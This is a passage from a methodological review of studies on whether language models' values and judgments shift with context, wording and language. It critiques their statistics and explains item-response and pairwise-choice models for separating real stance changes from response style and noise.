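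The test found a significant difference in 111 of 300 cases, or 37%. The rate was 40% for subjective questions and 31% for factual ones, and it ranged from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude. For Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in the control experiments, the counts given earlier give rates of 37% for context, 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for temperature. A rate of 5% is expected by chance.

The 5% for temperature is less informative than it looks, because the test largely cancels out the changes that temperature causes. Lowering the temperature pushes every split further from 50%, which raises the first country's share in some pairs and lowers it in others. The cancellation is useful in one respect, because contexts can also make a model more or less decisive. Claude picked the same winner in both orders 92% of the time in the neutral context and 72% on Reddit. If the test reacted strongly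 to decisiveness, this difference would have looked like a change in ranking.

The number of significant cases doesn't measure how large the shifts are. With four times as many runs and the same percentages, the $\chi^2$ of 5.1 in the example would become about 21. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer without reasoning, the number of significant cases rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, but contexts moved the gap between the Global North and the Global South by 1.3 positions instead of 2.0. The shifts were smaller but easier to detect, probably because the answers were less random. On life expectancy, nine of the ten pairs of contexts differed significantly even though every Northern country outranked every Southern one in all five contexts.

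The cases also overlap, because each context appears in four of the ten pairs. One unusual context could therefore make 40% of the pairs significant. On the question about vibes, Llama 3.3 70B had six significant pairs: all four with the video script and two of the other three with Reddit.

The comparison with paraphrasing is still fair, because both used the same test and the same number of runs. Its weakness is that Trhlik and colleagues tried only one alternative wording, which replaced phrases like "writing a news article" with "producing a news article" and left the questions about countries unchanged. With 3 significant results out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

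A second analysis tested each country's rank separately and corrected for the number of tests. It found significant changes in 8.9% of cases for paraphrasing and 35.6% for context. After that correction, 8.9% is too many to attribute to chance, so even this mild rewording had some effect, though a much smaller one than context.

### Whether the shifts recur

The best evidence for structured context-dependence is that the context effects reappeared when the tasks were paraphrased. Of the 60 cases, 31 were significant with the new wording, compared with 22 originally. The table shows Llama 3.3 70B's preference for the Global North on the subjective questions, measured as the average rank of the Southern countries minus that of the Northern ones. The highest possible value is 7.5.

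| Context | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Video script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The video script stands out under both wordings. The other four contexts are harder to tell apart because they span about half a position, and rewording alone moved the neutral figure by 0.27. Most of the reliable context effect on this measure therefore comes from the video script.

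The shifts also go in the same direction across models, which makes them less likely to be accidents of one model's training. The models shared a move towards the Global South in video scripts, and in the neutral context every model moved towards the Global North relative to its own average. Their overall preferences differed, though, with Mistral, Qwen and Claude favouring the Global South on subjective questions. Kerche and colleagues had earlier audited GPT-4o mini and reported a built-in preference for the Global North, but they asked only bare questions. Trhlik and colleagues point out that such audits measure models near the Northern end of their range.

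In a test of free writing, Trhlik and colleagues again found both differences between models and shifts that the models shared. Nine models wrote on 100 topics in the five contexts, and software scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. On average, differences between models explained 40% of the variance in the mean scores, differences between contexts another 40%, and the interaction between the two 20%. But the differences were tiny. The median text score was 0.3 percentage points from that of a reference text.

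### Rankings of outcomes and exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which assumes one ranking plus random error, to turn each context's choices among the 50 outcomes into utility scores. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. The outcomes ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so an AI model could rank many similar outcomes differently in different contexts without lowering the correlation much.

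Agreement was weaker within narrower groups of outcomes. Fourteen outcomes involved preventing one death or adding one year of healthy life in different regions of the world. For these, the average correlation was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 for each model's least similar pair of contexts. Some disagreement would be expected even from a model that values lives equally everywhere, because near-ties fall in a random order each time. But near-ties can't explain all of it, because 24% of the comparisons in this group still differed significantly when the researchers resampled the votes to allow for luck, as did 22% across all outcomes.

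They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes, setting the utility of "no change" to zero. If preventing a death scores 4 and receiving a million dollars scores 2, the first is worth twice the second. For every pair of outcomes, they divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median ratio, averaged over the models, was 2.47.

A ratio like this exceeds 1 even if the context has no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always above the smallest. The ratio's expected size depends on how accurate the estimates are.

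| Typical error in each exchange rate | Median ratio without any context effect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.57 |
| 40% | 2.47 |

The study gives no resampled baseline for this ratio. A researcher could easily make one by drawing five sets of votes from a single context, fitting the utilities to each and measuring how far the exchange rates spread.

Another result in the study suggests that luck isn't the full explanation. Qwen's median ratio was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 without it. The lower figure includes both luck and any real context effect, so the typical error without reasoning can't have been much above 14%. Reasoning may make votes noisier, but luck alone would produce 2.33 only if reasoning raised that error to about 37%.

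Exchange rates also depend on the zero point, which here is "no change". Trhlik and colleagues mention that Mistral strongly disfavoured "no change" in the Reddit context. Suppose two outcomes score 2 and 1, and the model then likes "no change" one unit less. The scores become 3 and 2, and the exchange rate drops from 2 to 1.5, although the distance between the two outcomes hasn't changed. A shift in "no change" alone can therefore alter every exchange rate in a context. Outcomes that score close to zero cause even larger swings, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies small errors. This may be why the most extreme 5% of pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more on average.

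The exchange rate between money and human life should be steadier, because large sums are less likely to score close to zero. It still varied across contexts by a median factor of 1.89. That figure also lacks a baseline, but it indicates how much the models' trade-offs changed better than 2.47 does.

### Retelling a dilemma from another point of view

Other experiments keep the task the same and change how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models decided who was at fault. The researchers counted a flip when the verdict on a rewritten post differed from the most common of three verdicts on the original.

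Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while changing the point of view flipped 24.3%. Without any edits, the models failed to give the same verdict in all three runs for 4% to 13% of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond ordinary noise.

However, the two measures aren't equivalent, because three verdicts have more chances to differ than two. If a model chooses between two verdicts with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, three runs fail to agree with probability $3p(1-p)$. A fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability $p(1-p)[1+4p(1-p)]$, which is between a third and two-thirds as large. This second probability is a fairer baseline for each model.

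| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Flips expected from repetition | Flips from surface edits | Flips from point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

The effect of surface edits is above the baseline for every model except DeepSeek, so these edits seem to change some verdicts. The effect of point of view is far above the baseline for all four models.

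Flips were most common where the model's verdict was already uncertain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 verdicts for each post in a subset of 200 and found that posts with more varied verdicts also had more flips after rewriting. Verdicts that blamed only the other person flipped 8.9% of the time, while those that blamed everyone or no one flipped about half the time.

### Whether a new narrator changes the question

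The 24.3% figure combines two kinds of rewriting. One, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts, told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". The other, which flipped 21.3%, kept the first person, removed references to Reddit and ended with a question like "Am I at fault?" Most of the effect therefore appeared without switching to the third person.

The likely reason is that both versions also changed the answer labels and the instructions. For the original posts, the models chose among the forum's own labels, such as "Everyone Sucks Here". For the rewritten posts, they chose among plainer labels, such as "Everyone at fault". Under the new labels, verdicts shifted away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one. A model might well be more likely to choose "Everyone at fault" than "Everyone Sucks Here".

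Changing only the instructions can have a large effect. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, which sits outside the user's message, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose this sample to include more fragile verdicts, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for all 2,939 posts. A cleaner test of the narrator would keep the labels and instructions the same in both versions.

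The rewriting may also have changed some facts. In one published example, "my ex" becomes "their partner". Two people checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

Even a rewrite that keeps every event the same might give a careful judge a reason to change the verdict. A first-person post is testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome, who may have left out unflattering details, while a neutral third-person summary presents the same events as established facts. A changed verdict is inconsistent if the model should take every detail as true, since the narrator is then irrelevant, but some changes are reasonable if the model should allow for a biased account.

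The models seem to treat the posts partly as testimony. When Gemini added a line in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 1.9 points. A line saying that other people had criticised the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions are evidence about whether someone behaved badly, so the second edit doesn't hold the question fixed.

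### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, kept the question much more tightly fixed. They studied gender stereotypes, not values, but few experiments control the context so precisely. In a typical item, a mechanic calls a customer to say that ___ has completed the repair, and the model has to fill the gap with "he" or "she". Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender.

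The researchers then put a sentence about the customer's car in front, referring to the customer as either "her" or "him". The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's. As a baseline, they used two unrelated sentences without pronouns to measure how much adding any text changes the answer.

All five models tended to repeat the gender from the added sentence. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, sentences with pronouns changed the answers more than unrelated sentences did. Without an added sentence, four of the five models chose "she" more often for roles that people rate as feminine. Adding a sentence mostly removed that link, so a researcher who tested only isolated sentences would have overestimated the stereotype's effect in two-sentence texts.

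### Contextuality-by-Default

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether the added pronoun only made "he" or "she" more likely, or affected the answers in a more complicated way. They used Contextuality-by-Default, a method that Ehtibar Dzhafarov and colleagues developed, which takes into account how often each answer occurs and how two answers are correlated.

Suppose a model answers two questions in the same reply, one about euthanasia and one about assisted suicide. It says yes to each question half the time in both news articles and school essays, but its two answers always match in the articles and never match in the essays. A researcher who looked at either question alone would see no effect of context. Yet the model can't be drawing its answers from one set of views that stays the same in both contexts, because then answers that matched in a news article would also match in an essay.

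Usually the individual answers shift too, and the method allows for that. If the share of yeses on euthanasia rises by 10 points, at least 10% of the answers to that question must have changed. If the share on assisted suicide rises by 5 points, at least 5% of those answers must have changed. These changes can alter the rate of matching by at most 15 points. In general, the answers are *contextual* if

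$$|\Delta P(\text{match})|>|\Delta P(\text{yes to A})|+|\Delta P(\text{yes to B})|$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two contexts. If matching drops from 90% to 50% while the individual shares shift by 10 and 5 points, the change of 40 points is too big for those shifts to explain.

Kumar and colleagues applied this method to 180 pairs of sentences. The share of pairs that were contextual ranged from 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4. A uniform habit of repeating the previous pronoun wouldn't produce this result. The researchers conclude that in these cases the model has no fixed bias that the context could shift, and that it forms its answer anew each time.

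That conclusion may be too strong. A pair counted as contextual if it was contextual under either order of the two pronouns, and the order made a big difference. For GPT-OSS-20B, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% when the feminine one did. Some of the effect may therefore come from a response style that interacts with the added sentence.

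Chance can also make results look contextual. If a model answers both questions by coin flip in both contexts, the true value of all three differences in the inequality is zero, so sampling error alone determines which side is larger. The estimates will satisfy the inequality about 22% of the time, however many runs the researcher collects. The rate is lower when the answers are nearly certain or the individual shares really shift between contexts. The percentage of contextual pairs therefore means little without a significance test or a simulated baseline.

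A model with stable values can also produce a contextual result. The hidden-order model described earlier would do so if its two rankings favoured the same answer to both questions in one context and opposite answers in the other. The rankings would stay the same, and only the answers they favoured would change.

### Asking in another language

Language is a context that researchers can't change without also changing the words. If a model gives different answers in Spanish and English, the cause could be the language or the particular translation. Researchers can separate the two by using several versions of the questionnaire in each language.

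Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, varied the language of the Political Compass, a 62-statement test that places people on an economic and a social axis. They gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They sent each statement separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and ran the test four times for each model and language. They then repeated the comparison with independent translations, paraphrases in all three languages and a different political test.

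Differences between languages persisted in all these versions, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording and the test. The evidence that language matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single estimate, such as how far one model moves to the left in French.

Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs of the five models, depending on the language and axis. If the orders in two languages were unrelated, five reversals would be expected. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that some of the reversals involved models that were very close together, so the reversals don't mean that the models' positions are random. Counting how many pairs reverse between two sets of English runs would show how much of the effect of switching languages is noise.

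By contrast, Weeber and colleagues, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found hardly any differences between languages when they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages. They included only models that had passed a robustness test, which may have excluded the models most sensitive to language.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe their results as differences in measured position and don't claim that models hold different political views in different languages, because even official translations may not be equivalent. Testing several Spanish versions can show that a shift doesn't depend on one translator's choices, but the versions may all differ from the English in the same way, for instance if a political term has no close Spanish equivalent.

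## Item-response models and tests of whether a question keeps its meaning

A set of related questions can help show whether a new language or context has changed a model's stance or only the meaning of a question. If the stance has changed, the answers to all the questions should shift, whereas a change in one question's meaning should affect only the answers to that question. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams and questionnaires, turns this idea into a statistical model.

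### Position, location and discrimination

The theory places each respondent at a position $\theta$ on a scale that nobody can observe directly, such as how much weight the respondent gives to personal autonomy. Each question, or *item*, has a location $b$ on the same scale, which is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to say yes or no. Its discrimination $a$ describes how steeply the probability of a yes rises around that point. The two-parameter logistic model combines them:

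$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

In other words, the log-odds of a yes are $a(\theta-b)$.

Suppose three questions all have a location of 0. They ask whether euthanasia is acceptable ($a=2$), whether adults should be free to refuse any medical treatment ($a=1$) and whether they should be free to ride a motorcycle without a helmet ($a=0.5$). A model at position 0.5 says yes to them 73%, 62% and 56% of the time, so its answers on euthanasia give the most information about its position. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that if a question has a discrimination of zero, every respondent says yes half the time and the answers carry no information about position.

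The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every position and every location leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixing the scale doesn't make positions comparable between groups. Comparing groups also requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that each question relates to the trait in the same way in every group.

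For ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the graded response model gives each question several thresholds. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) writes the probability of an answer in category $k$ or higher as

$$P(Y\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

and finds the probability of each category by subtraction. If the euthanasia question has four categories with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1.5, a model at position 0.5 strongly disagrees 5% of the time, disagrees 22%, agrees 61% and strongly agrees 12%.

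These models assume that agreement rises or falls steadily with the trait, which *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) describes as a well-known shortcoming. For example, both opponents of euthanasia and people who want it to be available more widely will disagree with the statement "Euthanasia should be legal only for the terminally ill". *Unfolding models* allow agreement to peak in the middle of the scale. A researcher who fits the wrong kind of model could mistake a steady change of position for a change in the question's meaning.

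### Two ways a context can change the answers

Suppose an AI model starts at position 0 and says yes to each of the three autonomy questions half the time. When the questions come up in a news article, the average rate of yes answers rises to 61%. At least three changes could produce that average.

| Question | Discrimination | Neutral | Position moves to 0.4 | Treatment question changes | Model agrees more |
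|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 2 | 50% | 69% | 50% | 61% |
| Refusing treatment | 1 | 50% | 60% | 84% | 61% |
| Helmets | 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 50% | 61% |
| Average | | 50% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

If the context moves the model's position, each question's log-odds change by that question's discrimination times the distance moved. Here the changes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the euthanasia answers change most.

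If only the treatment question changes, its location drops from 0 to −1.65 and the other answers stay the same. Perhaps, when the question appears in a news article, the model answers it as a question about what the law already allows. Psychologists call it *differential item functioning* when respondents with the same position have different chances of saying yes because of their group or, in this case, the context. It is *uniform* if only the location changes. If the discrimination changes too, the size of the gap depends on the respondent's position.

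If the model simply becomes more agreeable, the log-odds of every answer rise by the same 0.46, whatever the question's discrimination.

With 100 runs of each question, the jump to 84% on the treatment question would be obvious. Distinguishing a change in position from a greater tendency to agree would be harder, because the main evidence would be the 14-point gap between the euthanasia and helmet answers, which is only about two standard errors.

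If the context lowered the location of all three questions by 0.4, the answers would be the same as if the model's position had risen by 0.4, and even unlimited runs could not distinguish the two. Tests for differential item functioning therefore assume that some questions, called *anchors*, keep their meaning. They can show that one question has changed relative to the others, but not that all of them have changed together.

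Researchers usually estimate the discriminations by fitting the statistical model to many respondents. A researcher who tests one AI model in several contexts needs them less, because a change in the AI model's position always shifts the log-odds of its answers in the same proportions. If a news article shifts the log-odds on three questions by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, a context that moves the position twice as far should shift them by 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. If the proportions differ between contexts by more than chance would explain, either at least one question has changed meaning or the contexts affect more than one trait.

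*Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) used a test of this general kind to compare GPT-4's estimates of people's depression symptoms with the people's own reports. It fitted the Rasch model, in which every question has the same discrimination, and checked whether the nine symptoms' locations had the same order in both sources. The Rasch model is less suitable for the problem in the table, because under it a change of position shifts every question's log-odds equally, just as greater agreeableness does. To tell the two apart, researchers using it would need questions on which a yes means the opposite.

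### Reversed questions

"Doctors should never help a patient to die" is a reversed question, because agreeing with it implies less weight on autonomy. A change of position moves the answers to normal and reversed questions in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing moves them in the same direction. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this to separate the two. With $s_i$ for response style, their formula for the answer of respondent $i$ to question $j$ is

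$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+s_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, $k_j$ is 1 for a normal question and −1 for a reversed one, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. If $F$ is a respondent's average answer to the normal questions and $R$ the average answer to the reversed ones, the estimates are

$$\hat\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \hat s=\frac{F+R}{2}-m$$

On a five-point scale, a model that averages 4 on normal questions and 2 on reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no response style. A model that averages 4 on both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a tendency to answer one point too high. Without reversed questions, both models would score 4.

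Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to normal questions with their average answers to reversed ones. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 across models and from −0.82 to −0.69 across people. Under their formula, the share of the variance between respondents that comes from response style is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, which gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

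Response style can also make a questionnaire seem reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and attitudes to risk, the models' answers to different items were highly correlated when few or no items were reversed, and almost uncorrelated when about half were. This pattern held for all ten ways of presenting the questions, including with the answer options in reverse order. High internal consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model has the trait in question.

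Like Hung's instrument share, the figure of 81–90% describes differences between models. It would therefore be higher in a group of models with similar personalities, and it doesn't apply to any one model's answers. The sample also leaned towards small models, as 46 of the 56 were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Five of the 56 gave the same number to every personality question. The average size of the response style was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. The problem is therefore smaller in more capable models, though Meyer and colleagues still found it in versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

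A habit of agreeing is usually called *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect of acquiescence in human surveys is around 10%. Acquiescence doesn't fully describe the models that Meyer and colleagues tested, because some leaned towards the low end of the scale. Each model's tendency was stable within one type of questionnaire but less stable between types, so a correction estimated from a personality test may not work for a survey of values.

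Reversed questions can't remove *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A model with this tendency can agree that it helps others and disagree that it ignores them, just as a kind model would. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) instead has AI models choose between two statements that are about equally desirable, then uses an item-response model for comparisons to estimate each AI model's position on each trait.

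### Reversed options

The effect of answer order needs a similar correction. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time when "Yes" comes first and 40% when it comes second, which gives log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, measures the preference for yes, and half their difference, 1.30, measures the preference for the first option. Without the order effect, the model would say yes 71% of the time.

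Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed how much this correction could matter for earlier models. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and recorded the probability of each answer letter. All the models, especially the small ones, were biased in how often they chose "A". When they averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but on 19 of the 25 questions even GPT-4's answers were closer to an even spread than to the census results.

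A model that spreads its answers evenly will most resemble whichever group of people is most evenly divided, which gives a simple explanation for some claims about whose opinions models represent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys. However, a model that always chooses "A" also produces an even spread when its answers are averaged over different answer orders, so researchers should also report the results for each order.

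Option order affects newer models less on some tests. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), shuffling the options made little difference to the answers of 43 models, except for Llama 3.2 1B. But the base version of Mistral Nemo chose the first option on every policy question under both orders. Order can still affect a leading model when it answers without reasoning, as it did when Won and colleagues gave dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.8.

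### Political positions and inconsistency

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used item-response models to separate political leaning from reluctance to answer. They wrote 105 statements about economic and social issues and collected 105 open-ended responses to each from six models. These were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a left-wing and a right-wing version of each that the researchers had trained. Another model classified each response as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal to take a position.

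Wachter and colleagues used a two-parameter model for refusals ($R^2$ = 0.864) and a partial credit model for the remaining answers ($R^2$ = 0.896). The partial credit model is similar to the graded response model but compares each answer category with the next. GPT-3.5 declined to take a position 92.55% of the time and the original Llama model 55.02%, compared with 0.42–12.56% for the politically trained versions. When the original models answered, their scores fell between those of the left-wing and right-wing versions.

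Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than other studies suggest. Their evidence that models avoid answering is strong, but GPT-3.5 refused 92.55% of the time. That leaves only about eight answers per 105 statements, so its political score is based on an unusual selection of answers. A model can also lean substantially and still fall between two deliberately partisan models. The good fit is less impressive because training models to disagree makes their answers easy to tell apart.

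Aldahoul and colleagues placed AI models on the same scales as American politicians, judges and voters. For the judges, they fitted a one-dimensional item-response model to the votes of 16 Supreme Court justices and 40 AI models on 1,749 cases. They fixed the direction of the scale by giving the conservative Antonin Scalia a positive position and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg a negative one. Every AI model they plotted was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, but most looked moderate compared with the justices. When AI models answered 46 survey questions as if they were voters, all scored on the Democratic side, and several were more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

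Aldahoul and colleagues call these positions "role-conditioned" and don't claim that a model has a single underlying ideology. But the comparison can't show that the role changed a model's position, because the judges and voters had no questions in common to link the two scales.

They also repeated the survey questions with different instructions. For the 33 models that usually took a stance, agreement with the original answers (Cohen's kappa) averaged about 0.7 when the role was reworded or removed, and above 0.6 when the models had to answer "as an LLM". Asking the same questions in several roles provides the data needed to test for differential item functioning. But kappa only measures how many answers changed, not whether related answers changed together.

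To measure inconsistency, Aldahoul and colleagues coded conservative answers as 1 and liberal ones as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The average was 0.60 for models, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. The variance of two-valued answers like these depends only on how one-sided they are. A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers are on the same side, and 0.79 means about 73%. A moderate whose answers all follow from one position in the middle of the scale would therefore look very inconsistent.

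Their other measure has a similar problem. They fitted a two-parameter model to the 46 questions and used one divided by the standard error of each respondent's position. Once the discriminations are fixed, two respondents who answer every question and have the same weighted total get the same position and standard error, even if their answers differ. The measure therefore can't detect a respondent who gives radical answers to divisive questions and the opposite answers to easy ones. A *person-fit* test would do this by checking how unlikely someone's pattern of answers is given their estimated position.

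Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing, a pattern that a single left–right position describes poorly. But such cases were uncommon. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. That imbalance doesn't fit well with the paper's broader claim that models look moderate because strong partisan positions cancel out.

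### A dimension shared by 45 questionnaires

If response tendencies carry over from one questionnaire to another, models should differ in similar ways on tests of supposedly unrelated traits. Plisiecki and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scores of 50 models on 45 questionnaires. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variance between models. That sum explained 47.1% of the variance, compared with about 8% expected from unrelated random scores for the same number of models and questionnaires.

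Plisiecki and colleagues think the "Pinocchio dimension", as they call it, partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Three people rated the content of 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to be positively associated with the dimension, and socially desirable items negatively. When the researchers analysed all six ratings together, desirability had the stronger association (−0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life), but the six ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation between items.

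Further evidence came from a prompt that asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed less on many items, including some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score based on the items where disagreement fell correlated at 0.864 with the main dimension. Some correlation was to be expected, since Plisiecki and colleagues calculated both from the same original answers.

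Models from the same company can score very differently on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50 models; the highest score was 8.05. Two models could therefore get different scores on a questionnaire about values partly because one is more inclined to describe itself as having feelings. A context that encourages talk of feelings, such as writing a personal diary, could shift many scores at once without any change in values.

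### Whether a human test works on a model

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to using human tests on models at all unless someone has shown that the tests measure the same thing in both. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Formally, measurement invariance requires that

$$P(X\mid\theta,g)=P(X\mid\theta)$$

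where $X$ stands for the answers and $g$ for the group. Once the respondent's position is known, whether the respondent is a person or a model should make no further difference to the answers. A weaker version, *metric invariance*, only requires each question to have the same loading in both groups. A loading is similar to a discrimination and describes how strongly an answer depends on the trait.

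Similar average scores don't establish invariance. People average near the midpoint on many personality scales. A model that gives the same answer to every question also averages near the midpoint once the researcher flips the scores on the reverse-keyed questions.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an item about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%.

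But the human loading describes differences between people, while GPT-4's describes differences between runs of one model. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of open-mindedness, its runs would differ only by noise and the loading would be close to zero, even if the item distinguished GPT-4 well from other models. Indeed, Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 never varied its answer. They accept that treating a model as a population is disputable. Their example shows that the test doesn't work for comparing GPT-4's runs, but it doesn't show that the test can't compare different models.

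Other evidence supports their general point. In a study by Dorner and colleagues, described in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three models took a standard personality test. They agreed with both normal and reversed items, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers didn't form the five groups of related items found in people. Such problems also arise between human groups. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites research that found the World Values Survey's value scales unsuitable for comparing most countries, although a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values did better.

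How much invariance a researcher needs depends on the claim. Saying that Claude values tradition less than Swedes do requires invariance between people and models. If the claim is that Claude values tradition less in news articles than in school essays, the researcher needs invariance only between those two contexts, and at least some of the questions must keep their meaning in both. Evidence that a test works differently in people and models doesn't rule out this narrower comparison, but it is a reason to check which questions measure the same thing in models.

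### Finding enough respondents

Item-response models need many respondents. Wachter and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least five respondents per question, so their 105 statements would need at least 525. The larger studies described here had about 40 to 56 AI models as respondents, enough for roughly ten questions by that rule. AI models are also less independent of each other than people in a survey. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few pretrained ones.

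One solution is to treat *runs* as respondents, as Wachter and colleagues did to get 630 responses per statement. This assumes that runs vary in position as people do. If a model has one position and answers each question in a separate request, its first answer to one question is no more related to its first answer to another than to its second or third, so a researcher could shuffle that model's runs separately for each question without changing anything. Correlations between questions would then come entirely from differences between the six models. Asking all the questions in one conversation does connect the answers, but partly because the model can read its earlier answers.

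Another solution is to have one model answer as many *personas*, such as a retired nurse or a young conservative. The results then show how answers fit together across the people the model simulates, which may not be how the model's own answers fit together. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as simulated survey respondents and checked whether related subscales remained distinct. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales overlapped too much by a common standard, compared with 33% in the human data. Discriminations estimated from personas may therefore exaggerate how closely different attitudes are related.

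Using *contexts* as respondents is even riskier when studying whether values depend on context. Fitting one set of locations and discriminations to all the contexts assumes that the questions mean the same thing in each, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. A safer approach is to estimate these parameters from many models in one context, hold them fixed, and see whether they also fit the answers in another. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) does something similar with people and models, estimating the parameters from human answers and examining where the models' answers depart from them, without assuming that both groups have the same trait.

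## Pairwise choices: one noisy ranking or several rankings

Item-response models estimate a trait by comparing many respondents, but choices between pairs of options can reveal structure in a single AI model, because each choice limits what the others should be. An AI that prefers a malaria cure to a baldness cure, and a baldness cure to a free pizza, ought to prefer the malaria cure to the pizza. If it has one ranking and makes random errors, it should break this rule mainly among options it values about equally, while switching between several rankings can lead it to break the rule in other ways.

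### One ranking with random error

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option $i$ a score $\theta_i$. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95% of the time.

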